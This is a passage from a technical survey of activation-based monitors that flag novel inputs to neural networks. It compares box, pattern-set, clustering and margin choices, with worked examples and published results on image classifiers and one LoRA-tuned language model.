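Three layers with false-alarm rates of 2%, 3% and 4% have a combined rate between 4% and 9%, depending on how often they flag the same inputs. Detection rates are bounded in the same way. The upper limit on false alarms is useful for planning, because keeping three layers at or below 1% each guarantees at most 3% overall, however their alarms overlap.

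Separate and joined monitors differ once a class has several boxes. Suppose some sevens have a crossbar and others don't, and each kind has its own box in each of two layers. Separate monitors accept an input that falls only in the crossed box in one layer and only in the plain box in the other. A joined monitor with one box for crossed sevens and one for plain sevens rejects it. With three groups in each of three layers, separate monitors accept 27 combinations of boxes, while a joined monitor accepts three.

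Henzinger and colleagues use separate monitors for the layers, though they acknowledge that joining the layers is more precise. They argue that dependencies between layers matter less because of the network's hierarchical structure, and that a longer vector makes clustering harder. Yahiaoui and colleagues join the layers and avoid the clustering problem by clustering on fewer features than they use for the boxes.

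For pattern sets, the choice between joining layers and monitoring them separately matters even without clustering. In the previous section's model, the 40 independent neurons can be split evenly between two layers. With 6,000 stored inputs and a Hamming radius of zero, a joined set flags 34% of familiar inputs and 95% of novel ones. Two separate sets flag 12% and 78%, because each layer's pattern only has to match one stored for that layer. But a joined set with a radius of 1 does slightly better than the separate sets on both counts, at 10% and 81%. So splitting the layers reduces false alarms here mostly by making the monitor coarser, which increasing the radius can also do.

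If each layer has its own monitor, the engineer can also require more than one monitor to flag an input before raising an alarm. The table assumes three independent layers, each with a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%.

| Alarm if | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| any layer rejects | 14% | 94% |
| at least two layers reject | 0.7% | 65% |
| all three layers reject | 0.01% | 22% |

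Requiring two layers beats a single layer on both rates. Real layers would gain less, because each one computes its values from the one before, so they will often make the same mistakes. If all three always agreed, every rule would give 5% and 60%. Voting also works poorly when the problem is detectable in only one layer, which may well be the case for far novelty that shows up in early layers and near novelty that shows up in late ones. Accepting an input only if all layers accept it is safer in that case, if there is enough data to support the extra intervals.

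## How many neurons should be monitored, and which ones?

A monitor can cover all of a layer's neurons or only some. Ignored neurons may take any value, so with the same stored inputs, dropping neurons enlarges the accepted region, which can only lower the false alarm rate and raise the miss rate. For example, the stop sign monitor that Cheng and colleagues built in 2018 covered 21 of a layer's 84 neurons, so each string it stored matches 2⁶³, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, strings of the whole layer.

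Dropping neurons therefore also makes a monitor coarser, but it is a poor way to do so if all the neurons are equally informative. The table compares dropping some neurons with keeping them all and raising the Hamming radius, using the earlier toy model of a pattern set, with 40 neurons and 6,000 stored inputs.

| Monitored neurons | Hamming radius (r) | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
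| 40 | 0 | 34% | 95% |
| 20 | 0 | 6.0% | 53% |
| 40 | 2 | 2.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 40 | 3 | 0.4% | 38% |

Raising the radius to 2 beats dropping half the neurons on both rates, and raising it to 3 beats dropping three quarters of them. A larger radius tolerates a few departures but still uses every neuron. The choice of neurons matters more than their number, since dropping neurons makes more sense when some are uninformative, like the 360 irrelevant neurons that lowered the AUROC when added to this model.

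### Limits set by data and by memory

The amount of training data limits how many neurons a strict box can cover. By the rule of 2d/α, a guaranteed expected false alarm rate of 5% allows about n/40 neurons. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough for 125 two-sided neurons, or 250 if their values have a floor at zero. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, enough for 12 or 25. (If the neurons are correlated, a box can cover more of them at the same rate, but an engineer would have to measure how many.)

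Memory also limits how many neurons can be monitored, mainly for pattern sets. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit of a binary decision diagram at about 200 variables, one per neuron. Henzinger and colleagues' version of the pattern monitor worked on a layer of 40 neurons but ran out of memory, at 8 GB, on a layer of 84. No single limit holds for every network, because the size of a diagram depends on how much structure the stored patterns share as well as on the number of neurons. Even with 40 neurons, the pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build, compared with 8 seconds for boxes on four layers.

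Patterns can also be stored in a plain list instead of a diagram. A list of 50,000 strings of 84 bits takes up about half a megabyte. The monitor can compare a new string with each stored string of the predicted class and count the differing bits, which is slower than following a diagram but still quick for a few thousand strings. An engineer who wants to drop neurons only to save memory should probably change the data structure first. Monitors that use boxes don't have this memory problem.

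### Ranking neurons by their influence on the output

Cheng and colleagues rank neurons by how strongly they influence the score of the monitored class. They compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each neuron's value and keep the neurons with the largest absolute derivatives. In the last hidden layer, this derivative is just the neuron's weight, because the class score is normally a weighted sum of the neurons.

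The stop sign monitor's 21 neurons were chosen this way, but no monitor was run on all 84 neurons, so the effect of the selection is unknown.

The size of a weight is also a questionable measure of a neuron's influence. Doubling a ReLU neuron's values and halving its outgoing weights would lower its rank without changing the network's outputs or on-off patterns. Multiplying the weight by the neuron's average value on the class would avoid this. A neuron with the same large weight for every class also ranks highly, although it has no effect on which class the network predicts.

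### Projecting onto principal components

Principal component analysis replaces the neurons with weighted sums of them. The first component is the direction in which the training vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The engineer keeps enough components to account for a chosen share of the variance. Each component usually combines all the neurons, so the monitor still reads the whole layer but checks fewer values.

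*Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) applied this to three layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Keeping 99.5% of the variance reduced the layer nearest the output from 512 dimensions to 29. The two earlier layers hardly shrank, from 256 to 239 and from 512 to 463. For a two-sided box built from 5,000 images, going from 512 values to 29 lowers the upper limit on the expected false alarm rate from 20% to 1.2%.

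They fitted a normal distribution, rather than a box, to each class in the reduced space and flagged inputs with a low likelihood. They compared this with the Mahalanobis distance in the full space, which assumes that all classes have the same spread. With house numbers as the novel images, the AUROC in the layer nearest the output was 95.0% with the projection and 95.2% without it, so discarding 94% of the dimensions lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points. In the middle layer, the projection method raised the AUROC from 86.4% to 88.8% for house numbers and from 72.5% to 86.0% for scenes. But the projection removed only 17 of that layer's 256 dimensions, so most of the gain probably came from giving each class its own spread.

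### Learning a subspace during training

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, change the network itself. Their main experiments use a DenseNet-101, a convolutional network with 342 features in its penultimate layer. The procedure is:

1. For each class, multiply every feature by its weight for that class.
2. Keep the largest quarter of these products (85 of them) and add them up to get the class score.
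3. Train the network on these scores, so that it learns to recognise each class from a few features. The selected features can differ between classes and between inputs.
4. On a new input, measure the distance from its feature vector to the 20th-nearest training vector, and flag the input if the distance is too large.

On CIFAR-100, the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 47.21% with ordinary training to 31.25%, and classification accuracy rose slightly. When CIFAR-10 was the training set and CIFAR-100 served as near novelty, the miss rate fell from 58.34% to 50.10%.

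Two control experiments on CIFAR-100 suggest that the relevance of the selected features matters. Selecting features at random gave a miss rate of 42.21%, and selecting the least relevant ones gave 63.96%. About a third of the improvement appeared even with random features. This fraction is approximate because the baseline used the distance to the 200th neighbour instead of the 20th.

However, the distance in step 4 covers all 342 features. The experiment therefore shows that a network trained to rely on fewer features at a time can have a better feature space for detecting novelty, but not that a monitor should read only 85 of them. The benefit also depends on the detector. With the Mahalanobis distance, the miss rate on CIFAR-100 fell only from 56.93% to 55.05%, so a box might not gain much either.

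Ghosal and colleagues support the method with a theorem about estimating density from neighbour distances. It gives a lower bound on how far apart the estimated densities of familiar and novel inputs will be on average. The bound is the true difference minus an error term that grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where m is the number of features, N is the number of training inputs, and the distance is to the k-th neighbour. With k = 20 and N = 50,000, the part that depends on m is 0.98 for 342 features, 0.91 for 85 and 0.21 for 5. Going from 342 features to 85 barely changes it, so the theorem can't explain much of the measured improvement.

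### Summarising convolutional channels

Dropping most of the values in a convolutional layer would mean ignoring parts of the image. Yahiaoui and colleagues avoid this by summarizing each channel with its minimum, maximum and active fraction. For a layer with 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, like the last ones in a ResNet-18 for 32 × 32 images, this reduces 8,192 values to 1,536.

Summarizing a channel by its maximum can also help the monitor detect novel inputs that lack familiar features. Suppose a channel responds to wheels. Every training photograph of a car has a wheel somewhere, but no single position has one in every photograph. A box over the channel's values at each position after the ReLU then has intervals that all start at zero, so it accepts an image without wheels. The channel's maximum was positive on every training image, so its interval starts above zero and the same image triggers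 an alarm. However, a monitor that uses only the maximum can't detect that a wheel is in an unusual place.

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the statistics separately and together. The table gives AUROC.

| Values in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
| Channel minimum | 94.27% | 90.54% | 86.44% | 77.92% |
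| Channel maximum | 93.29% | 89.72% | 87.50% | 75.83% |
| Active fraction | 95.83% | 90.15% | 87.18% | 72.06% |
| All combined | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |

They recommend the combination as the most robust choice, though it is best in only two of the four columns. The minimum alone is at most 1.6 points worse and needs a third as many channel values. The active fraction is the best statistic for far novelty on CIFAR-10 but the worst by a wide margin for near novelty on CIFAR-100.

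Even after this reduction, a combined monitor covering two convolutional layers and the penultimate layer has 3,584 values. CIFAR-10 has enough data for only 125, and a strict box over 3,584 values would probably flag most familiar images. The exceedance count doesn't require every value to be inside the box.

### Do the discarded values carry the signal?

The main objection to selecting neurons or directions this way is that it uses only familiar inputs. A neuron that helps tell cats from dogs may not react to a lorry, and a novel input may stand out in a direction along which familiar inputs hardly vary.

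The two neurons from the previous section, whose values a and b never differ by more than 0.1 on familiar inputs, show how discarding low-variance components can make a monitor miss novel inputs. The principal components are essentially the sum a + b, with about 99% of the variance, and the difference a − b, with the remaining 1%. An engineer who keeps 95% of the variance drops the difference. The monitor then accepts the novel input with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, because its sum is in the middle of the familiar range, even though its difference of 0.8 is far above the familiar limit of 0.1.

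Ndiour and colleagues' results show that this can happen in real networks. Besides the likelihood, they computed a reconstruction error by projecting a vector onto the kept components, mapping it back to the full space, and measuring how far it had moved. This distance depends only on the discarded directions. If the columns labelled PES in their results report this error, its AUROC for house numbers in the CIFAR-10 layer nearest the output was 96.7%, compared with 95.0% for the likelihood inside the subspace. With the 99.5% cut, the discarded directions hold only 0.5% of the variance on familiar images, yet they separated novel images at least as well as the kept directions did.

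This was not the usual result, though. In the middle layer, the reconstruction error reached only 48.5%, about the same as chance, against 88.8% for the likelihood. Across three networks, several layers and two sets of novel images for each, it beat the likelihood in 5 of 20 comparisons. (They tuned the share of variance to keep on a separate set of novel images, so some of these scores may come from a different cut.)

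The comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues includes ViM, a detector that combines the class scores with the part of the feature vector outside a main subspace. On convolutional networks, ViM's AUROC for far novelty was 1.1 to 7.5 points higher than that of the highest class probability alone on all four benchmarks. For near novelty, it was 3.9 to 5.3 points lower on three of the four. The directions outside the main subspace may be more useful for detecting far novelty than near novelty, but ViM differs from the highest class probability in more than one way.

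Evidence also supports keeping the relevant neurons. If novel images mostly lack familiar features, as Dietterich and Guyer found, the neurons that support a class should have unusually low activations on those images. An on-off pattern can capture this as a flipped bit, whereas an interval that starts at zero still includes low activations. Ranking neurons by influence therefore probably suits pattern sets better than boxes with such intervals.

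DICE, another detector that Ghosal and colleagues tested, removes about 90% of the weights into the output layer of a trained network and keeps those that contribute most to the class scores. On CIFAR-10, its miss rate at 5% false alarms was 20.83% for far novelty and 58.60% for near novelty, which is harder to detect. The same kind of score without pruning had miss rates of 28.40% and 50.64%, respectively. The weights that mattered little for the known classes therefore seem to have hurt detection of far novelty but helped detection of near novelty.

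An engineer who projects onto principal components can monitor the discarded directions too, by adding the length of the discarded part to the box as one more value. In the CIFAR-10 example, this makes 30 values instead of 29, and the upper bound on the expected false alarm rate stays at 1.2%. The components fit the training vectors especially well, so the discarded part will tend to be longer on new inputs of familiar kinds than on the training inputs. Its limit should therefore come from held-out data.

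### Dropping neurons that a proof doesn't need

A stricter test of a neuron's relevance is whether it is needed to prove what the network will do. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposed describing a class by an activation pattern in which each neuron is fixed on, fixed off or left free. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues look for the pattern with the fewest fixed neurons. They start by fixing the neurons whose state is the same on nearly all training inputs of the class. They then free one neuron at a time and check whether a verification program can still prove that the network assigns the class to inputs with that pattern. If the proof fails, they fix the neuron again.

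On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the search reduced the number of fixed neurons in the pattern for the digit 0 from 751 to 480. The share of test images of 0 that matched the pattern rose from 71.51% to 98.78%. If the pattern served as a monitor, freeing 36% of the neurons would remove about 96% of its false alarms. The search took 751 runs of the verification program. A randomised version took 33 runs and left 532 neurons fixed, with 93.01% of the test images matching the pattern.

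The effect on misses could be just as large, but Geng and colleagues didn't measure it with novel classes. They estimate that the region of images matching the pattern grew by a factor of about 10⁸. The proof covers only the network's prediction, so a picture of a shoe that matches the pattern will also be classified as a 0. The search frees neurons because they aren't needed to guarantee the prediction, and these could be the ones that would have distinguished the shoe from a 0.

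They did test adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them, on a much larger network. None of these images matched their patterns, but the patterns were too large to verify and matched only about 40% of the training images in their class. The altered images also showed familiar objects, so they are a poor test of whether new kinds of object would match the patterns.

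### Is there a best number?

None of these experiments varies the number of monitored neurons while holding the network, the layer and the false alarm rate fixed. Ghosal and colleagues come closest, having tried keeping between 5% and 75% of the features on CIFAR-100. Keeping 25% worked best, and every setting beat ordinary training, but 5% was clearly too few. However, they trained a new network for each setting and always computed the distance on the full vector.

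The best share of neurons to monitor didn't carry over to other networks either. Choosing it with random-noise images as a stand-in for novel inputs gave 5% for a ResNet-50 and 35% for a ResNet-101 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. If both have the standard 2,048 features, that is about 100 and 720 features, compared with 85 for the DenseNet.

The best number of neurons to monitor depends on how often novel inputs leave a neuron's interval, which the engineer usually doesn't know when building the monitor. In the earlier model with two rates, where novel inputs leave the interval five times as often as familiar ones, the difference between detections and false alarms peaks at about 200 neurons. The peak moves to about 350 if novel inputs leave it only twice as often, and to about 66 if they leave it 25 times as often.

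## How finely should the stored region be divided, and how far enlarged?

After choosing the layer and the neurons, an engineer can still adjust the region in two ways. One is to split a class into clusters and give each its own box, which removes empty space and so reduces misses. The engineer can also widen the boxes to leave more room for familiar inputs, which reduces false alarms. These adjustments work against each other, and some published monitors use both.

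### What clustering gains and costs

Clustering sorts the vectors of a class into k groups whose members lie close together. The monitor stores one box per group and accepts a vector if any box of the predicted class contains it.

How much empty space clustering removes depends on how the vectors are spread. Suppose they lie along the diagonal of a cube, so that all d neurons rise together. Cutting the diagonal into k equal pieces gives k small cubes that together fill a fraction k¹⁻ᵈ of the original. With ten pieces, the cubes fill 10% of the area for two neurons and a billionth of the volume for ten. If the neurons' values are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the vectors already fill the single box, so clustering removes almost no empty space.

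The cost is that each box has only about n/k vectors to set its bounds. With independent two-sided neurons and equal clusters, the expected false alarm rate of a single box becomes

$$1 - \left(\frac{n/k-1}{n/k+1}\right)^d \approx 1 - e^{-2dk/n}$$

provided that the boxes don't cover for one another, meaning that a vector just outside its own group's box doesn't land in another group's. For an MNIST class with 6,000 training images, this gives:

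| Clusters (k) | Inputs per box | 40 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1.3% | 16% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 2.6% | 29% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 6.4% | 57% |
| 10 | 600 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 120 | 49% | 100% |

If every neuron has a floor at zero, the exponent halves, and ten clusters over 512 neurons flag 57% instead of 82%.

Making the clusters unequal doesn't help much. A cluster with m of the n vectors receives about m/n of the new familiar inputs and flags about 2d/m of those, so it adds 2d/n to the overall rate whatever its size. As long as the rates are low, each further cluster on the 40-neuron layer therefore adds about 1.3 percentage points.

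A vector outside its own group's box can fall inside another group's box only if the two boxes overlap or nearly touch on every neuron. Clear separation on even one neuron prevents this, however well the vector fits on the others. The formula is therefore most accurate for well-separated groups. Clustering is also most useful for these groups, because they have the most empty space between them.

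### When to stop splitting

Henzinger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It tries to minimise the inertia, which is the sum of the squared distances from the vectors to their centres. More clusters nearly always reduce the inertia, so the engineer needs a rule for stopping. Henzinger and colleagues start with one cluster and add more until the relative improvement falls below a threshold τ:

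$$1 - \frac{\text{inertia}_{k+1}}{\text{inertia}_k} < \tau$$

If the inertia is 100 with one cluster, 80 with two and 76 with three, the improvements are 20% and 5%. With τ = 0.07, the value used on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search stops at two clusters. A smaller τ gives more clusters and a tighter region.

The same τ can mean very different things in different layers. Take d independent neurons, each spread evenly over the same range. Cutting the class in half along one neuron, which is about the best that two clusters can do, removes three quarters of that neuron's variance, so the inertia falls by 0.75/d. That is 37.5% for two neurons but only 1.9% for 40. From 11 neurons upwards, the rule with τ = 0.07 would never make a first split. (In this example it would be right not to, since there is no empty space.)

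A more worrying case is a class made up of 20 tight, equally large groups, all the same distance apart. Splitting it in two reduces the inertia by only 1/19, or 5.3%, so the rule stops at one cluster, although 20 clusters would remove nearly all of it. Groups at similar distances from one another are common in high dimensions. Trying several values of k before stopping would avoid this problem.

### Clustering coverage

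Wu and colleagues wanted to measure how much space a given τ removes. Their clustering coverage compares the boxes of the clusters with the single box around the whole class. It divides each interval of the large box into n equal parts, where n is the number of vectors, which gives nᵈ cells. The coverage is the share of these cells that the small boxes touch. (Neurons that have the same value on every vector don't count towards d.)

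The paper's example has five vectors, (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The large box that encloses them is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0], divided into 5 × 5 = 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The first three vectors form one cluster, whose box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] touches four cells. The other two form a second cluster, whose box [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3] touches three. The coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. The small boxes take up only 12.5% of the large box's area, but the coverage is higher because it includes the whole of any cell that a small box touches.

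With 6,000 vectors and ten neurons, there are about 6 × 10³⁷ cells, too many to list. Wu and colleagues instead count the cells in each box by multiplying the number of parts it spans on each neuron. Adding these counts gives an upper bound on the coverage, because cells in an overlap are counted more than once. Subtracting the overlap of every pair of boxes gives a lower bound. On the output layer of their MNIST network, the relative difference between the two bounds was below 0.1%.

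Coverage changed mostly at middle values of τ and hardly at all near 0 and 1. They therefore use repeated halving to find the ends of this middle range, and tune τ only within it. This is an easy way to narrow the choice because it needs no novel inputs.

Coverage is much less informative in high dimensions, because small cuts to many neurons' intervals together remove most of the volume. If a small box spans 90% of the large box's interval on every neuron, it covers 35% of the volume for 10 neurons, 1.5% for 40 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ for 512. Coverage also doesn't measure whether novel inputs fall in the space that clustering removed, or how many familiar inputs the tighter boxes will flag. In the five-point example, giving every vector its own box lowers the coverage from 0.28 to 0.20, which counts as an improvement, but the monitor then accepts only exact copies of its training vectors.

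### What happened when τ changed

In their MNIST experiment, Wu and colleagues varied τ from 1 to 0.01. On the output layer, which they report in most detail, most of the boxes were too coarse and produced very few false alarms but a great many misses. Lowering τ could greatly reduce the misses, and it usually did not reduce the number of correctly accepted digits until τ was below 0.1.

This suggests that clustering adds few false alarms, but the output layer has only ten values. With about 6,000 images per class, the formula gives an expected false alarm rate of 0.3% for one box per class and 3.3% for ten. On a layer of 512 neurons, ten boxes per class could flag most familiar inputs.

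The best τ also differed between classes. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, the monitor's performance didn't depend on τ. Wu and colleagues recommend tuning τ separately for each class and layer, and report that this always gave a higher F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than one shared value. However, separate tuning can't do worse on the data used for tuning, because the shared value is among the options. Measuring how much of the gain is real therefore requires data not used for tuning.

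Their monitor returns "uncertain" when an input falls in an overlap between boxes for correct and wrong predictions. Frequent uncertainty suggests, without any need for novel inputs, that the boxes are too coarse or that the network itself doesn't separate correct from wrong predictions. Lowering τ usually removed the overlap, but a very small τ can leave a single vector in each cluster, and boxes that are single points hardly ever overlap. An engineer who keeps lowering τ until the uncertainty disappears could end up with a useless monitor, so it helps to check the number of vectors per box as well.

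### Cluster number and linkage

Wu and colleagues left open which clustering algorithm suits a monitor best. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested this in 2026 by varying the algorithm and the number of clusters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Besides k-means, they tried hierarchical clustering, which starts with every input as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Its versions differ in how they measure the distance between clusters:

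- Single linkage uses the closest pair of members. It tends to produce long chains, which fit badly into boxes, and the AUROC barely changed with the number of clusters.
- Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, which keeps clusters compact. On CIFAR-10, more clusters improved the detection of both near and far novelty. On CIFAR-100, they slightly worsened the detection of near novelty.
- Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs, and its results were typically between the other two.

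K-means did worse than complete linkage. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to Euclidean distances becoming less informative in high-dimensional spaces. It may also be because k-means minimises the average distance to a centre, whereas the size of a box depends on its outermost members.

They attribute the loss on CIFAR-100 to the small number of training images, which makes the extremes of each cluster unreliable. By default, they divide a class of n images into √n clusters, which gives 70 clusters of about 71 images on CIFAR-10 and 22 clusters of about 23 images on CIFAR-100. If inputs are exchangeable, a new value falls outside its own cluster's interval with a probability of about 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and 8.4% on CIFAR-100. A familiar image would then have about 100 of its 3,584 monitored values out of range on CIFAR-10 and about 300 on CIFAR-100. The larger number makes it harder to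 detect the subtle differences in novel images that resemble the training data.

A strict box monitor with √n clusters would flag nearly every image. Even with 40 neurons and 6,000 inputs, its expected false alarm rate would be about 64%. The exponent 2dk/n becomes 2d/√n, so halving a low rate would take four times as much data instead of twice as much. The good results with many clusters on CIFAR-10 therefore depend on a score that tolerates some out-of-range values.

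### Clustering on one set of features and bounding another

Henzinger and colleagues cluster the same values that they bound with boxes. Adding neurons to the monitor therefore also makes clustering harder, because distances between vectors become more alike. Yahiaoui and colleagues use different values for the two steps. For convolutional networks, they cluster on the fraction of each channel that is active, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences, and then draw the boxes using all the monitored values of the images in each cluster. With two layers of 512 channels, the clustering uses 1,024 values and the boxes use 3,584.

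For fully connected networks, they cluster on-off patterns by Hamming distance, so that few neurons can switch on or off within a box and each box covers inputs that the network processes in much the same way. While the pattern of a ReLU network stays the same, every neuron's value before its ReLU is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the inputs that share a pattern and satisfy the box form one convex piece. If the intervals of b neurons include both positive and negative values, the accepted inputs can form up to 2ᵇ pieces, which is 8 for three such neurons and about a trillion for 40.

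In their experiments, the choice of clustering features made little difference. They compared the active fraction, the channel minimum, the channel maximum and the penultimate layer, while the boxes always bounded the same values. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, where single runs also varied by up to about a point. The penultimate layer was the best for near novelty on CIFAR-100 and the worst for far novelty. None of the four options clustered on all 3,584 bounded values, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain from separating the clustering features from the bounded values.

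Clustering takes little computing time. On CIFAR-100 it took 14 seconds, compared with 46 seconds to run the training images through the network and less than a tenth of a second to compute the bounds. The lasting burden is storage, since k boxes need 2dk numbers and the n original d-dimensional vectors need nd. With n/2 clusters, the boxes would take up as much memory as the data they were meant to summarise.

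### Would a different shape help?

An engineer can also try to remove empty space by changing the shape. Besides boxes, Henzinger and colleagues tested balls and octagons. A ball has one radius in every direction, so the neuron with the widest range makes the region too wide for all the others. They found balls too coarse to be effective. (Rescaling the neurons first would remove the difference in ranges, but not the correlations.)

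An octagon adds diagonal limits to the box by storing the lowest and highest recorded sum and difference for every pair of neurons. It can therefore reject the earlier vector with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, whose values are in range but too far apart. An octagon needs 2d² limits in total, while a box needs 2d.

The expected false alarm rate is at most the number of limits divided by n + 1, by the same counting argument as for boxes. For 40 neurons and 6,000 inputs, the shapes compare as follows.

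| Shape | Limits | Highest possible expected false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around a fixed centre | 1 | 0.02% |
| Box | 80 | 1.3% |
| Octagon | 3,200 | 53% |

The true rate for an octagon should be well below 53%, because many of its limits depend on the same neurons and a single unusual input will often set several of them. But the guarantee is 40 times weaker than the guarantee for a box.

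On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues compared octagons on the second-to-last layer with boxes on four layers. The boxes detected more novel inputs, raised fewer false alarms and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This is a good practical argument for boxes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the boxes were used on three more layers.

### Widening the boxes

Widening a box moves its limits outwards after the engineer has built it. Suppose the interval of neuron i has centre cᵢ and half-width hᵢ. The smallest enlargement factor at which the box contains a vector v is

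$$\gamma(v) = \max_i \frac{|v_i - c_i|}{h_i} - 1$$

if v is outside, and with several boxes the smallest of their factors applies. For class A of the toy network, whose box is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51], the vector (0.53, 0.48) needs a factor of 0.09, because its first value is 0.12 from the centre and the half-width is 0.11. The vector (0, 0.35) needs 3.33, and (0.45, 0.30) needs 5. Widening the box by 10% therefore admits the near miss and still rejects the other two. It does nothing about (0.30, 0.51), the vector in the empty corner, which was inside all along.

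Henzinger and colleagues computed this factor for every test image in an MNIST experiment with five known and five unknown digits. They could then plot the errors for all enlargements and choose a setting from the plot. The smallest factor that removed every false alarm was 0.09. Because this value came from the same test images, some later images will need a larger one. The test set had roughly 5,000 images of known digits, so the chance that the next such image needs a larger factor than all of them is about one in 5,000, which is low enough for most purposes.

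Because data was scarce on GTSRB, they widened the boxes by 10%. They also raised τ from 0.07 to 0.3 to get fewer clusters. The formula supports using fewer clusters. For 84 neurons with a floor at zero and 900 images, it gives an expected false alarm rate of 9% with one box, 37% with five and 61% with ten.

The effect of the widening depends on the tails of the neurons' distributions. Widening an interval by 10% adds 5% of its width at each end. With 1,000 training inputs:

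- If a neuron's values are spread evenly over a fixed range, this removes practically all of its false alarms.
- If they are normally distributed, the chance that a new value is out of range falls from 0.2% to about 0.07%.
- If they follow an exponential distribution with a floor at zero, it falls only from 0.1% to about 0.07%, because the highest values are so far apart.

Suppose a monitor watches 40 independent neurons with normally distributed values, and novel inputs produce the same average but a standard deviation 30% larger. Widening the box by 10% lowers the false alarm rate from 7.7% to 2.8% and the detection rate from 47% to 27%. Dropping neurons to reach the same false alarm rate would leave only 14 of the 40 and lower the detection rate to 20%. Widening every interval a little is therefore the better way to make this box coarser, just as raising the Hamming radius was for pattern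 sets.

### Margins based on the standard deviation

A margin proportional to the width of the interval works poorly for small clusters. Ten values from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, and 1,000 values span about 6.5. Widening each interval by 10% adds 0.15 standard deviations at each end for the ten values and 0.32 for the 1,000, so the box with less data gets the smaller margin. A box around a single vector has no width, so a proportional margin cannot enlarge it.

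*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) moves each bound outwards by Δ standard deviations of that neuron's values within the cluster. A cluster with few vectors therefore gets about the same margin as one with many, though a cluster with only one vector still gets none.

They applied it to a language model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned to answer medical questions. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The monitor reads the 32 output values of one such matrix and uses k-means boxes. The table gives the share of questions that the monitor rejected. The medical questions were paraphrased but familiar, so rejecting one was a false alarm.

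| Margin (Δ) | Medical, paraphrased | Anatomy | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64.4% | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 45.4% | 70% | 86% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 39% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | 9% | 22% | 55% | 54% |

False alarms and detections both fall as the region grows, because a larger region rejects fewer inputs. The difference between them is largest at Δ = 0.4 for anatomy and at Δ = 0.8 for law and computer science, so the best margin depends on which novel inputs the engineer expects. No margin in the table works well. At Δ = 1, the boxes did worse in all four columns than the Mahalanobis distance, which rejected 6% of the medical questions, 24% of anatomy, 81% of law and 97% of computer science.

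Changing the network helped far more than changing the margin. Wu, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned the model again with an added penalty that pulls the feature vectors of a question and its paraphrase together. They then chose Δ so that the monitor accepted 95% of a calibration set of familiar questions. The boxes now rejected 3% of the paraphrased medical questions, 55% of anatomy, 95% of law and 84% of computer science. The Mahalanobis distance on the same model rejected 7%, 25%, 96% and 77% of the same four sets, respectively.

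Measured in standard deviations, the boxes had to grow further with the penalty, although Wu, Duan and colleagues write that it limits how far they need to grow. At Δ = 1, the new model's boxes still rejected 40% of the paraphrased medical questions, compared with 9% before, so reaching 3% took a larger Δ. The absolute margins could still be smaller if the standard deviations shrank. Each novel subject had only 100 questions, and the team used one small model and few random seeds, so differences of a few points mean little. The gain on anatomy, from 22% to 55% with fewer false alarms, is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

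## Does counting violations work better than requiring every neuron to be in range?

A strict box over hundreds of neurons flags most of the familiar inputs, because a single out-of-range value triggers an alarm. An engineer can instead count the out-of-range values and raise an alarm only when the count reaches a threshold. With the same intervals and a well-chosen threshold, counting can't do worse than the strict box, which is the special case with a threshold of one.

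### Count and distance

Yahiaoui and colleagues call the number of out-of-range values the exceedance count. If a class has several boxes, the monitor counts the violations for each box of the predicted class and keeps the lowest count:

$$\text{count}(v) = \min_{B} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}\big[v_i \notin [a_i^B, b_i^B]\big]$$

Here B runs over the boxes of the predicted class, and the term in the sum is 1 if the value is out of range and 0 otherwise. The count is the smallest number of neurons the monitor would have to ignore before some box accepted the vector. (The Hamming radius does the same job for pattern sets.)

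The exceedance distance adds up how far the values are out of range:

$$\text{distance}(v) = \min_{B} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \max\big(a_i^B - v_i,\; v_i - b_i^B,\; 0\big)$$

For class A of the toy network, whose box is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51], the scores are:

| Feature vector | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.53, 0.48) | 1 | 0.01 |
| (0.45, 0.30) | 1 | 0.15 |
| (0, 0.35) | 2 | 0.40 |
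| (0.30, 0.51) | 0 | 0 |

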